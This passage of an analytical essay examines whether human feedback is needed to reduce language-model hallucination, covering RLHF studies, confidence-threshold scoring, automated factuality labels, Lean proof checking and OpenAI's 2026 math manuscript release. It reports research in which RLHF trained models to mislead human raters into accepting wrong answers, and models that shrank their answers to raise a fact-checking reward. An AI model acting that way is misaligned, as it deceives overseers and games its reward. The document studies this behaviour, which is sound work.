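Early evidence for RLHF came from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who applied it to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, the trained model made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The drop can't be attributed to negative feedback alone, because the researchers first trained the model on answers that people had written, which are positive examples.

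Raters can also reward a model for seeming right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge an answer and compared their verdicts with the known correct ones. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems.

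These mistakes are worse than random ones. Random errors can average out with more labels, but training on these mistakes moves the model towards answers that raters tend to misjudge.

Feedback training may also weaken detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions grew from 0.7 percentage points before post-training, which included RLHF, to 7.4 points after it.

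Correct labels don't guarantee fewer errors either, because the effect depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, a model never loses by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks score answers this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to gain

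$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. Guessing a stranger's birthday then loses about 8.97 points on average, so the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. Both scoring rules use the same labels, and only the second discourages the guess.

Some of the clearest improvements in accuracy came from automated labels. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ranked pairs of answers by estimated accuracy without human raters, using either a retrieval system or the model's own confidence. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on these rankings. The resulting model's rate of factual errors was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions than that of Llama 2's chat version, which Meta had trained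 with human feedback. The study compared only two particular sets of labels, and Meta's raters judged general helpfulness and safety as well as accuracy.

A model can also raise its accuracy by claiming less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a reward from an automatic fact-checker alone led to less detailed or less relevant answers. When the reward also counted detail and relevance, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six benchmarks, and detail rose by 23%. The theorem on breadth shows that labels make it possible to avoid this trade-off, but in this experiment the model avoided it only after the researchers changed the reward.

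### Labels that don't come from raters

In support of step 3, Karbasi and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaProof and a paper on formal mathematical reasoning, neither of which is about human raters. AlphaProof writes proofs in *Lean*, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and it learns from the results of those checks. It is a good example of training on negative signals, but the signals come from a machine.

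Proof checkers, software tests and reference documents can all show that something is false, each with its own gaps.

| Source | What shows that a claim is true | What shows that it is false | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | An accepted proof of the claim | An accepted proof of its denial | Claims with neither proof |
| Tests of a program on some of its possible inputs | Nothing, if the claim covers every input | A failed test | Behaviour on untested inputs |
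| Reference documents | A passage that supports the claim | A passage that contradicts it | Claims that the documents don't mention |

How much a proof checker helps depends on what the domain contains. If the domain contains Lean proofs, the checker can label any of them on request. A detector then needs no examples, because it can search the domain and output 0 once it finds a faulty proof that the model can produce.

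If the domain contains theorems instead, a faulty proof doesn't make the theorem false. Running the checker on every possible proof produces a stream of provable statements, which are positive examples. Labeling a statement 0 requires a proof of its negation, and some statements can be neither proved nor disproved.

Software tests have the same asymmetry as the detector in the second theorem, since one failed test proves that a program has a bug, but no finite number of passed tests can rule bugs out.

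### Mathematical manuscripts with and without machine checks

A release by OpenAI shows both the use and the limits of machine-checked labels. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

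A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, and that the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims. The commentator thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

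Kalavasis and colleagues exclude miscalculations when they explain hallucination informally, so they would not call a sign error a hallucination. In the formal game, however, any statement outside K counts as a hallucination, including one that results from a miscalculation.

Three withdrawals don't give an error rate. OpenAI chose the 722 manuscripts as significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and experts could not have read most of them in one day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is most concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

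The machine-checked results may not be the ones that experts most want checked. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae, he found seven of them notable, and only one had a Lean proof.

Lean's verdict also applies only to what is written in Lean. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge, finds that the written proof and the Lean proof differ. At one point the Lean proof takes out the second power of an auxiliary function where the written proof takes out the fourth. At another, only the written proof relies on an earlier publication.

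Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the theorem has a reliable label but the written proof does not. Mathematicians can rely on Lean for whether the theorem is true, provided that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they still have to check any step they want to reuse from the paper.

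### The kind of information and where it comes from

Defenders of Karbasi and colleagues' conclusion can reply that it concerns labelled information, and that human judgement is one source of it. The second theorem doesn't depend on who or what supplies the labels. On this reading, raters' mistakes and limited coverage are reasons to improve the feedback, but don't count against the conclusion.

Many questions also have no good substitute for human review. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems and wrote that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. People also take part when a machine does the checking. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI states that its staff helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. In October 2026 it announced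 a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that five physicists are holding the proof back until they are convinced that it is correct.

A weaker version of "necessary" also survives. Let L be a candidate with no tell-tale set, and suppose a detector receives some other signal in addition to the true statements. If that signal could be exactly the same for every smaller candidate as for L, the adversary could send it and otherwise use the same strategy as before, and the detector would fail. A signal that makes detection possible must therefore help to distinguish L from smaller candidates. In other words, it must carry some information about where the truth ends. (This argument is a small extension of the earlier proof and does not appear in the paper.)

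Labelled falsehoods provide this information, but so do complete lists, true denials and suitable computational traces. With this reply, the claim about information holds, but it becomes much broader than a claim about human feedback. The reply also doesn't settle how developers should use the information. The second theorem is about a detector that leaves the language model unchanged, so it supports a separate filter trained on labelled errors at least as directly as it supports RLHF.
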